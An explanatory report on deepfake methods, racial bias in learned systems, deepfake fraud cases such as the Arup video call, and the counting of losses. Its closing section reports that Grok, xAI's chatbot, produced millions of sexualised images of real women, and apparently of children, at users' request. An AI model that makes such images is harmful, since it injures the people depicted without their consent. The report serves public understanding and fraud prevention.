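# Deepfake video and racial discrimination by machine learning: ten documented cases

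## How deepfakes are made and how learned systems discriminate

In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Researchers, journalists and courts have documented two kinds of harm from such software. People use generative models, which produce new images, sound and video, to make deceptive recordings. Models that score or sort people often treat racial groups unequally, in many cases without anyone intending it.

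A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio, made with machine learning, that falsely shows a person doing or saying something. The term has no sharp boundary. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from ordinary colour correction, through a news picture with a digitally thinned crowd, to techniques that attribute invented words or acts to someone. Face swapping, lip synchronisation, voice cloning and text-to-video generation are all at the far end, and each requires something different from the forger.

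### Faces, voices and whole scenes

A face swap replaces the face in an existing video with another person's and keeps the original pose, expression and lighting. Early programs did this with an encoder and a set of decoders. The encoder reduces any picture of a face to a short list of numbers for pose, expression and light, and each decoder learns to turn such a list back into one particular person's face. Running an actor's face through the encoder and then the victim's decoder produces the victim's face with the actor's expression. The method needed many pictures of the victim, from different angles and in different light, and had to be trained again for every new victim. Gazis and colleagues point out that too few pictures, or too little variety in them, led to visible errors at unfamiliar angles.

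Generative adversarial networks made deepfakes more realistic. One network generates faces, a second learns to distinguish them from photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, later models such as SimSwap could swap faces between people they had not been trained on, and the most recent ones are based on diffusion, the method behind current video generators. Forgers no longer had to train a model themselves, so they no longer needed a large stock of pictures or much technical skill.

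Lip synchronisation redraws the mouth in a genuine recording to match a new soundtrack and leaves most of the recording unchanged. It suits a forger who already has footage of the victim talking. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual test collection for deepfake detectors, describes a system that does this in real time and a newer group of "talking-head" models that need no footage. These models animate a single portrait, generating the lip movements, expressions and head motion together. This considerably widens the pool of possible victims beyond people with hours of available video, such as politicians and actors, because almost everyone has a photograph online.

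A voice-cloning system computes a numerical summary of timbre, rhythm and accent from a sample of speech. It then combines the summary with new text, and a component called a vocoder converts the result into sound. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only the first two recordings of each speaker. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. For pairs of different but similar real speakers, the median listener answered "same person" in only 11% of trials, so a general tendency to give that answer does not explain the result.

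The same service produced a fake phone call in which President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call reached an estimated tens of thousands of them in January 2024. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the audio for $150 on a platform that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month, and the political consultant behind the call later received a $6 million fine. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Brief training does not seem to protect listeners either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed people's brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make them better at detecting those voices.

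A text-to-video model produces a clip from a written description, and most current ones work by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to real clips until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to remove it in small steps. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical version of the description. Most systems do this on a compressed form of the video because raw video contains so much data. A few seconds of footage can come to several hundred thousand units of visual data, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026). Faces, light and background must also stay consistent from frame to frame, which explains why early clips were short and the things in them tended to lose their shape.

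A forger using text-to-video needs no source footage and hardly any skill beyond describing a scene. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. Because the people in such a clip may not exist, a forger can make a false video about a riot or an ethnic group without choosing an individual victim.

### What video generators could do in late 2026

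By late 2026, video models could also generate sound. OpenAI's Sora 2 brought synchronised dialogue and sound effects to a consumer app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, but competitors have since surpassed it. *MAGI-2* (2026), the 24 November announcement from the Chinese company Sand.ai, describes a model that generates up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one pass and accepts up to 20 reference pictures, clips and recordings. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, makes clips of three to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech. Users can then edit a clip turn by turn in conversation and keep the parts they want, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). The model's predecessor could already continue an existing video from the last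 frame. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* presents this feature as a tool for longer storytelling, but it would work equally well for adding a false ending to a real recording.

Video generators have become more widely available as well as better. Google offers 15-second generation at no extra charge in its Vids app. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put its Seedance 2.0 generator into the editing app CapCut, where paying users in the United States, Japan, Latin America and several other regions can use it, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), which summarizes another site's ranking, reports that at least one model with open weights, which anyone may download and modify, ranked among the top three for quality in November. Google hides a watermark in every Omni clip and asks people to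 record themselves reading numbers aloud before it creates an avatar of them, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. But when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no company screens the request.

People are poor at recognising generated video, though their accuracy depends on the clip. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated videos. They classified 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used nine generators to continue real footage of wars, disasters and emergencies from its first frame. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open models as generated, 52.9% of those from closed commercial models, and only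 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. In an earlier experiment with fabricated political speeches, which Barrington and colleagues cite, accuracy was 80% or more. Generators have improved since then, but familiarity probably matters too, because most viewers know how a president talks but few know what a particular street looked like after a flood.

### Four routes to unequal treatment

A model that scores people can disadvantage a racial group even if its developers never mention race. The simplest cause is unbalanced training data. Training usually adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the examples, so a group with few examples has little effect on that average. Suppose a face-matching program gets 2% of pictures wrong for a group that makes up 95% of the data, and 20% wrong for the remaining 5%. Its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, so the seller can truthfully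 advertise 97% accuracy.

This kind of imbalance is common. Of the 220 speakers in the collection that Barrington and colleagues used, 158 identified as White, 39 as Black and 26 as Asian, with some giving more than one answer. A model trained on those recordings would learn from about four White speakers for every Black speaker. Collecting more examples often helps, but not always, because the measurement itself may work less well for some people. Some deepfake detectors look for the faint colour changes that a pulse causes in facial skin, and Gazis and colleagues list variation in skin tone among the factors that weaken or corrupt that signal.

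A badly chosen label can make a model discriminate even when the training data are plentiful and balanced. The label is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict, and it may differ from what the model's users care about. Suppose a school district wants to find pupils who need tutoring. It has no record of need, so it trains a model on who received tutoring in the past. If Black families had less access to tutors, the model will learn to rate Black pupils as needing less help. The model may predict the label almost perfectly, so testing it against the same records will not reveal the error. To detect it, someone must ask what the records measure and compare them with another measure of need.

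Deleting race from a model's inputs usually fails to prevent discrimination because other inputs act as proxies. A proxy is a variable that carries information about race, such as a postcode in a segregated city, a first name, a school or a language spoken at home. A model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak proxies to predict race fairly well, even if no developer intended it to. Some proxies are hard to remove because they also carry legitimate information. Distance from a workplace, for example, may predict both lateness and race in the same city. Without data on race, an organisation also cannot easily check whether its model treats racial groups alike.

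Feedback from past decisions can turn a small or accidental difference into a large one. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month, and police record 30% of offences where they patrol and 10% where they do not. One month, by chance, they record 11 offences in North and 10 in South, so a program that assigns patrols by recorded offences sends the patrol to North. The next month, police record 30 offences in North and 10 in South. A model trained on those figures rates North three times as dangerous, although the districts differ only in the patrol. A similar problem arises in lending. A bank learns whether its approved borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, so a mistaken low score for a whole group can go uncorrected for years.

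### Error rates and calibration

Saying that a model is "less accurate" for one group is too vague, because false positives and false negatives harm different people. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly flags, such as genuine videos called fake. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, such as fake videos called genuine. People make both kinds of error too. When Barrington and colleagues asked listeners whether single clips were real or generated, the listeners called about 33% of real voices artificial and about 39% of clones real.

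The table below uses invented numbers to show how the rates can differ between groups. A clinic with 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B uses a model to flag patients it predicts will miss their appointments.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and missed the appointment | 35 | 21 |
| Flagged, but came | 15 | 9 |
| Not flagged, but missed the appointment | 5 | 7 |
| Not flagged, and came | 45 | 63 |
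| False positive rate | 15 of 60 = 25% | 9 of 72 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 40 = 12.5% | 7 of 28 = 25% |
| Share of flagged patients who missed | 35 of 50 = 70% | 21 of 30 = 70% |
| Share of unflagged patients who missed | 5 of 50 = 10% | 7 of 70 = 10% |

The last two rows concern calibration. A score is calibrated across groups when the same score means the same chance of the outcome in each group. This score is calibrated because a flagged patient in either group has a 70% chance of missing the appointment. Yet a reliable patient in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Both descriptions are correct, and the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, centres on which one should count as fairness.

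Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what the clinic does with the flag, so the same error rates can hurt either group more. If the clinic double-books flagged patients, those who turn up on time have to wait, and this burden falls more heavily on group A. If it phones flagged patients with a reminder, the harm falls on patients who needed a call but weren't flagged, and group B fares worse.

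### Intent, impact and kinds of harm

Discrimination is intentional when someone treats people differently because of their race. In one incident recorded on the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology* page, students reportedly posted racist deepfake videos in which a New York school principal appeared to threaten Black students. The students chose that purpose, whatever software they used. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than another. The clinic's double-booking rule would be an example, since it applies to every flagged patient alike but disadvantages reliable patients in group A more. Showing disparate impact requires only a difference in outcomes, not proof of a motive. Whether that difference is unlawful depends on the country and the field, and hiring is the most developed case.

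The difference is not always easy to apply to a learned system. A developer who never thought about race has no discriminatory intent, but intent is harder to rule out when an agency learns of a disparity and keeps using the model. Much then depends on what the agency knew and when, which no test of the software can establish.

The harms also fall into two kinds. Allocative harm is the unequal distribution of something that matters, such as a job, medical care or liberty. Representational harm is the depiction of a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Investigators can measure allocative harm by counting who received what. Measuring representational harm requires people to judge what pictures or videos convey, and they disagree. Representational harm may also have no identifiable victim, which makes compensation hard and lawsuits rare. It can still be serious, and one case can involve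 both kinds, as when a real person loses a job because of a demeaning video of them.

### How harms get on record

Most people first encounter these cases through news reports, which incident databases try to organize. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors group reports of the same event under one number, write a summary, and list who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Nearly every summary includes "reportedly" or "allegedly". Often nobody knows which product the forger used, so the entry lists the developer as "deepfake technology". An entry can establish that credible outlets reported an event and on what date, but not how common such events are. For example, the database holds 30 reports on the deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and two on the racist videos of the principal, a difference that reflects press attention.

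The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news automatically. One entry, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025*, has a summary and a classification rationale that are both tagged "[AI generated]", with a notice that the contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD. The summary puts the growth in the volume of deepfakes at nearly 900%, but gives no starting figure and does not identify who did the counting. The software also classified the underlying article as a single incident, although the entry describes it as covering a year of scams, harassment and misinformation. The monitor is useful for finding cases because automatic labelling can cover far more news than editors can. However, its totals are a poor basis for claims about trends, and a figure like the 900% needs to be traced to its source before anyone repeats it.

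An audit systematically tests a system's outputs or errors, usually by comparing groups, and supplies the rates that news reports lack. A good audit can show how much more often a given version of a system errs for one group than for another. It does not show that the errors injured anyone, and its results may no longer hold after an update. To compare racial groups, auditors also need to know the race of the people in the test set and use it in their analysis. Barrington and colleagues recorded their speakers' race, but their main statistical models included only age and gender, so those models don't show whether clones of Black speakers were more or less convincing than clones of White speakers.

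A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than an audit. The researcher changes one thing, such as the name on an otherwise identical job application, and any consistent difference in the response must come from that change. But the conditions are artificial. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* knew that some of the clips were generated and had nothing to do but judge them. A frightened parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the telephone has no such warning and can't focus only on whether it is real, so people are probably worse at detecting fakes in daily life than in the laboratory.

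Court files are most useful for studying individual cases. Judges can compel a company to hand over internal documents and can hear witnesses under oath, so a trial may establish what a system did to one person and what its operators knew. But much of a case file is weaker evidence, because a complaint gives one side's allegations and a settlement usually ends the matter before any court has made a finding. Lawsuits also can't be used to calculate a system's error rate, because the people who sue are an unusual group who noticed the harm and have a lawyer.

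Leaks expose material that owners will not release and courts have not demanded, such as memos, training data or the variables in a secret risk score. They can show how an organisation built a system and whether anyone inside warned about it. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, and the organisation may dispute whether the documents are complete or current. The most useful leaks include the model itself, because outside researchers can then run it on their own cases and compare the scores by group.

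## The Arup video call and deepfake fraud

In January 2024 an employee of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting in which every other participant was fake. Hong Kong police publicised the case on 4 February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Most of what the public knows comes from police briefings, because no trial has tested the evidence. According to the law firm Saunders, police had announced no arrests almost two years after the fraud.

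### The message and the meeting

The employee worked in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. In mid-January he received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Kong (*‘Everyone looked real’*). The secrecy made him suspect phishing, a fraud in which a message imitates a trusted sender. Police told Magramo that he dropped his doubts after the video call because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he knew (*British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*).

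The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the fullest account of the call. The sender invited the employee to an "encrypted" meeting with four to six others, some of whom resembled staff from the head office finance department. The employee introduced himself briefly and had no other chance to speak. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it abruptly. Further payment instructions then came by instant message, according to *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong government to a legislator in June 2024.

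The Standard reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week. He learned of the fraud about a week later, when he contacted the British headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), after the money had gone.

Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, but ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* noted that the company would not confirm the reported loss. Arup also said nobody had compromised its internal systems. Rob Greig, its chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). An authorised employee made the payments, so software that looks for intruders would not have detected the fraud.

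### Recorded faces and a check that came too late

Police concluded that the scammers had prerecorded the faces. Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who briefed reporters, said they had made the fakes from YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated. He added that the recordings involved no dialogue with the victim, and the government's later reply gives the same account. The World Economic Forum's introduction to its interview with Greig describes the employee as "talking to" deepfakes, which suggests more capable software than the fraud needed, since the scammers could succeed with recorded clips and an excuse to leave.

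The fake chief financial officer also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call. Prerecorded video is much harder to pass off as live in a one-to-one call, and the published police statements do not explain how the scammers managed it. The statements also do not identify the software or explain how the scammers knew which colleagues the employee would recognise. Much of the detail about the group meeting seems to come from the employee's memory, and the government's reply mentions no recording of it.

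The group format helped the fraudsters in two ways. The employee had doubted that his chief financial officer wrote the message, and each familiar face on the call seemed to confirm that he had. But everyone on the call had reached him through the sender of that message, so they gave no more independent confirmation than a second message would have. The group also made a recording less noticeable, because in a meeting of six, most people sit quietly while the most senior person talks. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates seldom interrupt them. They also claim to be busy, so that they can leave before anyone asks for clarification.

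A call to the head office, on a number from Arup's own directory, would probably have stopped the first payment. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor-education body, passes on police advice to call the person directly, agree on a secret code word in advance and verify transfers through several channels. Arup's staff did hear from the impostor through several channels, but the scammers had opened all of them. The employee therefore has to choose the channel, preferably one that reaches someone outside the office, since a second approver in Hong Kong might have received the same fake messages.

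Police also recommend tests during the call, such as asking the other person to turn their head or cover part of their face. Either test would have exposed a recording, but only if a finance worker had been willing to interrupt his chief financial officer. A telephone call afterwards is socially easier and also works against ordinary impersonation. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (October 2026) described a WhatsApp call in which a supposed chairman persuaded a chief executive to authorise a $36.3 million transfer. The chief executive, too, discovered the fraud only by checking after the payment.

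### From recorded meetings to live interviews

Criminals have continued to use recorded meetings. The Hong Kong government reported that in May 2024 a worker at another multinational in the city spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million. Two years later a victim in Singapore lost at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, according to The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes of Singapore PM* (2026).

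In the Singapore case, police obtained footage of the meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz by supposed ministers, foreign officials and financiers. Police concluded that the scammers had laid false audio over recorded video, because the speakers' lips did not match the words and all the speech came through one account. The fake Wong closed by acknowledging the victim's attendance, so the scammers had tailored at least one clip to their target. Afterwards a false lawyer contacted the victim separately and asked for the money. As at Arup, the scammers used the meeting to establish trust and a later message to collect the money.

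Live impersonation requires software that can replace a face while the impostor moves and answers questions. After the fraud, Greig tried open-source software on himself and produced a real-time deepfake in about 45 minutes, though he did not find it very convincing. Job interviews are now a good place to look for such systems because an applicant cannot answer unexpected questions with a prepared clip.

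On 4 March 2026 a Japanese company held an online interview for an engineering post with someone who appeared to be Kenbun Yoshii, a real IT executive in Tokyo. Investigators found irregularities in the picture and sound that suggested a deepfake, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1421*. Yoshii said that someone appeared to have misused his public photographs and career details. Asia Today's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces* (2026) reported that experts saw a possible link to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. *Incident 1421* describes the tactics as consistent with such a link but does not attribute the interview to North Korea. It lists the applicant as unknown and the video manipulation as "purported".

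Some live fakes still fail simple tests. A recruiter told Fortune (2025) that she had asked an applicant to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt a face filter, and the applicant left the call at once. But ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) describes how Jason Rebholz, who had studied deepfakes for years, was almost fooled by one while hiring a security researcher. Visual tests will probably become less useful as the software improves, while checking someone's identity by calling a known number does not depend on picture quality.

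### Official loss figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest American figures. It counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first edition to separate those that mention AI. The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or business partner to obtain a payment.

| Complaints to the FBI centre in 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
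|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.88 billion | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | $363 million | $12.6 million |

AI-related cases made up about one in 180 complaints of business email compromise and 1% of the losses. Arup's loss would equal about 85% of that year's AI-related total for such fraud. Most of the $893 million comes from investment fraud, where criminals often use chatbots to write to thousands of people at once. The $893 million therefore covers fraud involving any kind of AI, and the share due to deepfakes is unknown.

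The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, as PPC Land explains. The count therefore excludes victims who never realise that a voice or face was synthetic. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* reports an Experian survey of nearly 1,000 senior fraud managers, 58% of whom said they struggled to tell whether an attack had involved synthetic media. The count can also include cases that didn't involve AI, because a victim may blame AI for a good human impersonation. Dollar losses also leave out some harm. The FBI notes that fake job applicants generally seem to want access to private computer networks, so a case like the Tokyo interview may add nothing to the total even if the impostor gets the job.

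A Hong Kong legislator asked the government about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024. Police had recorded three cases of deepfake fraud from 2023 to the end of May 2024. Two of them, Arup and the smaller company, cost a total of HK$204 million. Online fraud reports for January to May rose by less than 1% on the previous year, but losses also increased, and a police source told the South China Morning Post that the two cases partly explained the increase. Their combined loss equalled about 13% of the HK$1.61 billion lost to online fraud in the same months a year earlier.

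### Counts from companies that sell detection

Private companies publish much larger and more precise-looking totals. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) counts 1,567 unique incidents worldwide in 2025, an average of about 131 a month. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that IdentifAI, another detection company, counted 3,165 in March 2026. A reader who compared the two monthly figures would infer a 24-fold increase within a few months.

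That inference would be wrong, because the companies counted different things. Resemble worked from reported incidents, 81% of which a single outlet had covered. IdentifAI attributed less than 1% of distribution to traditional and news media and more than a third to social networks. It also included generated text, which made up only 1.3% of incidents. Counting each copy of a fake advertisement as a separate incident can increase the total enormously, even if the number of victims stays the same.

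IdentifAI's own trend is also hard to interpret. Its 10,000 incidents cover 2020 to 2026, but nearly a third of them fall in March 2026. Deepfakes did become easier to make, and an editor at the Associated Press told Digiday that misleading AI images had increased during the war in Iran. But a company will also find more fakes if it monitors more sites or improves its detector. The rise from four incidents in January 2020 to 3,165 in March 2026 combines growth in deepfakes with growth in the ability to find them, and the two can't be separated using the published summary.

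Resemble's headline reports $1.28 billion in losses from deepfake fraud, but its table lists $74.9 million for corporate fraud and $1.34 billion for consumer fraud, which add up to about $1.41 billion. An earlier version of Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* labels the table's figures "total verified financial damage", so the extra $130 million or so is not marked as unverified. The report also puts the incidents' combined audience at 296.4 billion and calls this 37 times the world's internet population. That implies 8 billion internet users, which is roughly the population of the whole world, including people without internet access.

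One consumer case accounts for $700 million of the losses, which is 55% of the headline figure, or about half of the table's total. If the estimate for that case were wrong, or if deepfakes had played only a small part in it, the year's total would fall by about half. Similarly, the largest corporate case accounts for $35 million of the $74.9 million in corporate losses, or almost half.

Duplicate reports can inflate both incidents and losses. Resemble reduced 3,253 reported incidents to 1,567 unique ones, so more than half were repeats. The OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026) groups three articles about the Zoom fraud, one of which gives the loss as 15.3 million Malaysian ringgit instead of 4.9 million Singapore dollars. A program that matched articles by amount could count them as different crimes. If a program counted the loss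 separately in each of 30 news reports about a fraud the size of Arup's, $25.6 million would become $768 million. But merging can also cause undercounting. The AI Incident Database groups a new event with an earlier one if the causes, harms and AI system are the same, so a count of its entries can understate how often a scam recurs.

Undisclosed losses are harder to correct for. Resemble found no loss figure for 71% of its 41 corporate frauds and 83% of its 289 consumer frauds, and concludes that the true toll is "likely far greater". Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and Arup would not confirm its loss. But an incident may also lack a figure because the victim hung up and lost nothing, and large losses are more likely to make the news than small ones. By Resemble's percentages, about 61 frauds have a known loss, with an average of $23 million. Applying that average to all 330 frauds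 would give a total of about $7.7 billion. Without the $700 million case, the average falls to about $12 million and the total to about $3.9 billion.

Both companies benefit commercially from alarm about deepfakes. Their counts may still be accurate, but this is a reason to ask for the list of cases and the counting rules before relying on them. Resemble offers to email its complete methodology to people who request the full report. An adviser to IdentifAI told Digiday that journalists need near-real-time tools to cope with verification, which is the kind of product the company sells.

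## Sexualised images and videos made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced millions of sexualised images on Musk's social network X. Many were made from photographs of real women, and some from photographs of children. Grok posted the images users asked for on a public account, so researchers could sample them directly. This left a much fuller record than exists for deepfake frauds, whose counts depend on victims' complaints and press reports. Most of the evidence therefore concerns still images. Researchers know far less about the videos, which users could make in private on Grok's app and website.

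Nonconsensual intimate imagery is the usual term for sexual or nude images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. It covers both genuine recordings and synthetic ones.

### Two weeks on X

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting for adult content to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, as PetaPixel reported in *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). In December xAI opened image generation and editing to everyone on X, according to a Virginia lawsuit covered in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and type "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread.

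*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, the user asked for an image.

Demand jumped after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), an analysis for The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

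X limited image requests to paying users on 9 January (8 January according to the Times). Verified accounts made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The limit shut out most users but did not change what the software would do for paying users. Holyrood reported that on 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

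AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing around New Year, and fewer than 10% did by 13–14 January. Most of the drop came before the announcement or at about the same time. Having fewer users would not by itself lower the share, so xAI had probably already begun filtering requests, unless paying users wanted different pictures. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered the separate app or website.

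### The estimate of three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then used those shares to estimate the totals for all the images.

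A random sample differs from the full set by chance. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margins below use this formula and a total of 4.62 million, the unrounded figure that CCDH's results imply.

| | All sexualised images | Those appearing to show children |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the sample of 20,000 | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65.0% | 0.505% |
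| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
| Margin of error, in images | about 30,600 | about 4,500 |
| Margin as a share of the estimate | 1% | 19% |

The second estimate is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,800 to 27,900. Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on how CCDH defined a sexualised image. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or with sexual fluids, but also of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The picture of himself that Musk shared would meet this definition, as would an ordinary beach scene.

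CCDH also did not examine the users' prompts. It therefore could not distinguish an edited photograph of a real woman from an image of an imaginary one generated from text, or tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok changed it, a problem that *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* raises. CCDH did not say in its report how many images lacked consent, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026). Bouchaud found that users mostly summoned Grok under other people's posts, which suggests that many of the images were nonconsensual. But his figure includes people who only wanted a question answered, so it can't be used to count those images.

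Classification adds another uncertainty. Engadget reported that CCDH used an AI tool to classify the sample, but SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quoted a CCDH spokesperson who called the sample "manually reviewed". Both can be true if people checked the software's labels. A net error of two percentage points would change the total by about 92,000 images, three times the sampling margin. Errors have a larger proportional effect on rare categories. If the reviewers or the software wrongly placed one in every 1,000 of the other images in the child category, those errors would account for about 20 of the 101.

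The child estimate varied between samples. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 20,000 images, Google's Gemini model classified 2%, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in revealing clothes. Bouchaud looked through these images and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, fewer than a third of CCDH's 101. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the two results don't contradict each other, because he sampled mostly earlier days and counted only female subjects. Quoting the 2% as the share of sexualised child images would overstate his finding by a factor of about 13.

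### Other counts

Conger and colleagues at the Times reached a lower figure than CCDH. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Both groups had nearly the same total for all Grok images, so the difference comes almost entirely from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and the Times described its estimate as conservative. The Times did not measure consent either.

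Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times's estimate is equivalent to about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's to about 11,400. The three figures cover different days, and all depend on a judgement of what is sexual. At the lowest rate, Grok would produce about 160,000 such images a day. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite.

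### What is known about the videos

None of these estimates includes video. The only large figure for video comes from xAI, which announced in February that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos of all kinds in 30 days (Social Media Today, 2026). The announcement included no breakdown by content, so the share that sexualised real people cannot be worked out from it. A share of one in 1,000 would mean more than a million such videos in a month, while one in 100,000 would mean about 12,000.

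Bouchaud reviewed about 800 archived links to images and videos from Grok Imagine for the WIRED article *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*. Some videos were fully pornographic, including two that depicted Diana, Princess of Wales. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. It gave French authorities material that seemed to show minors. Both sets show what Grok could make, but neither was a random sample of its output, so they don't show how often people used it that way.

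A woman in Wyoming alleges in a lawsuit that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from a single photograph of her, taken when she was about 11. The company behind Grok sent only one tip about her to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, according to the complaint described by Michigan Public (2026). A sample of public posts on X would have missed the material if the stepfather kept it private.

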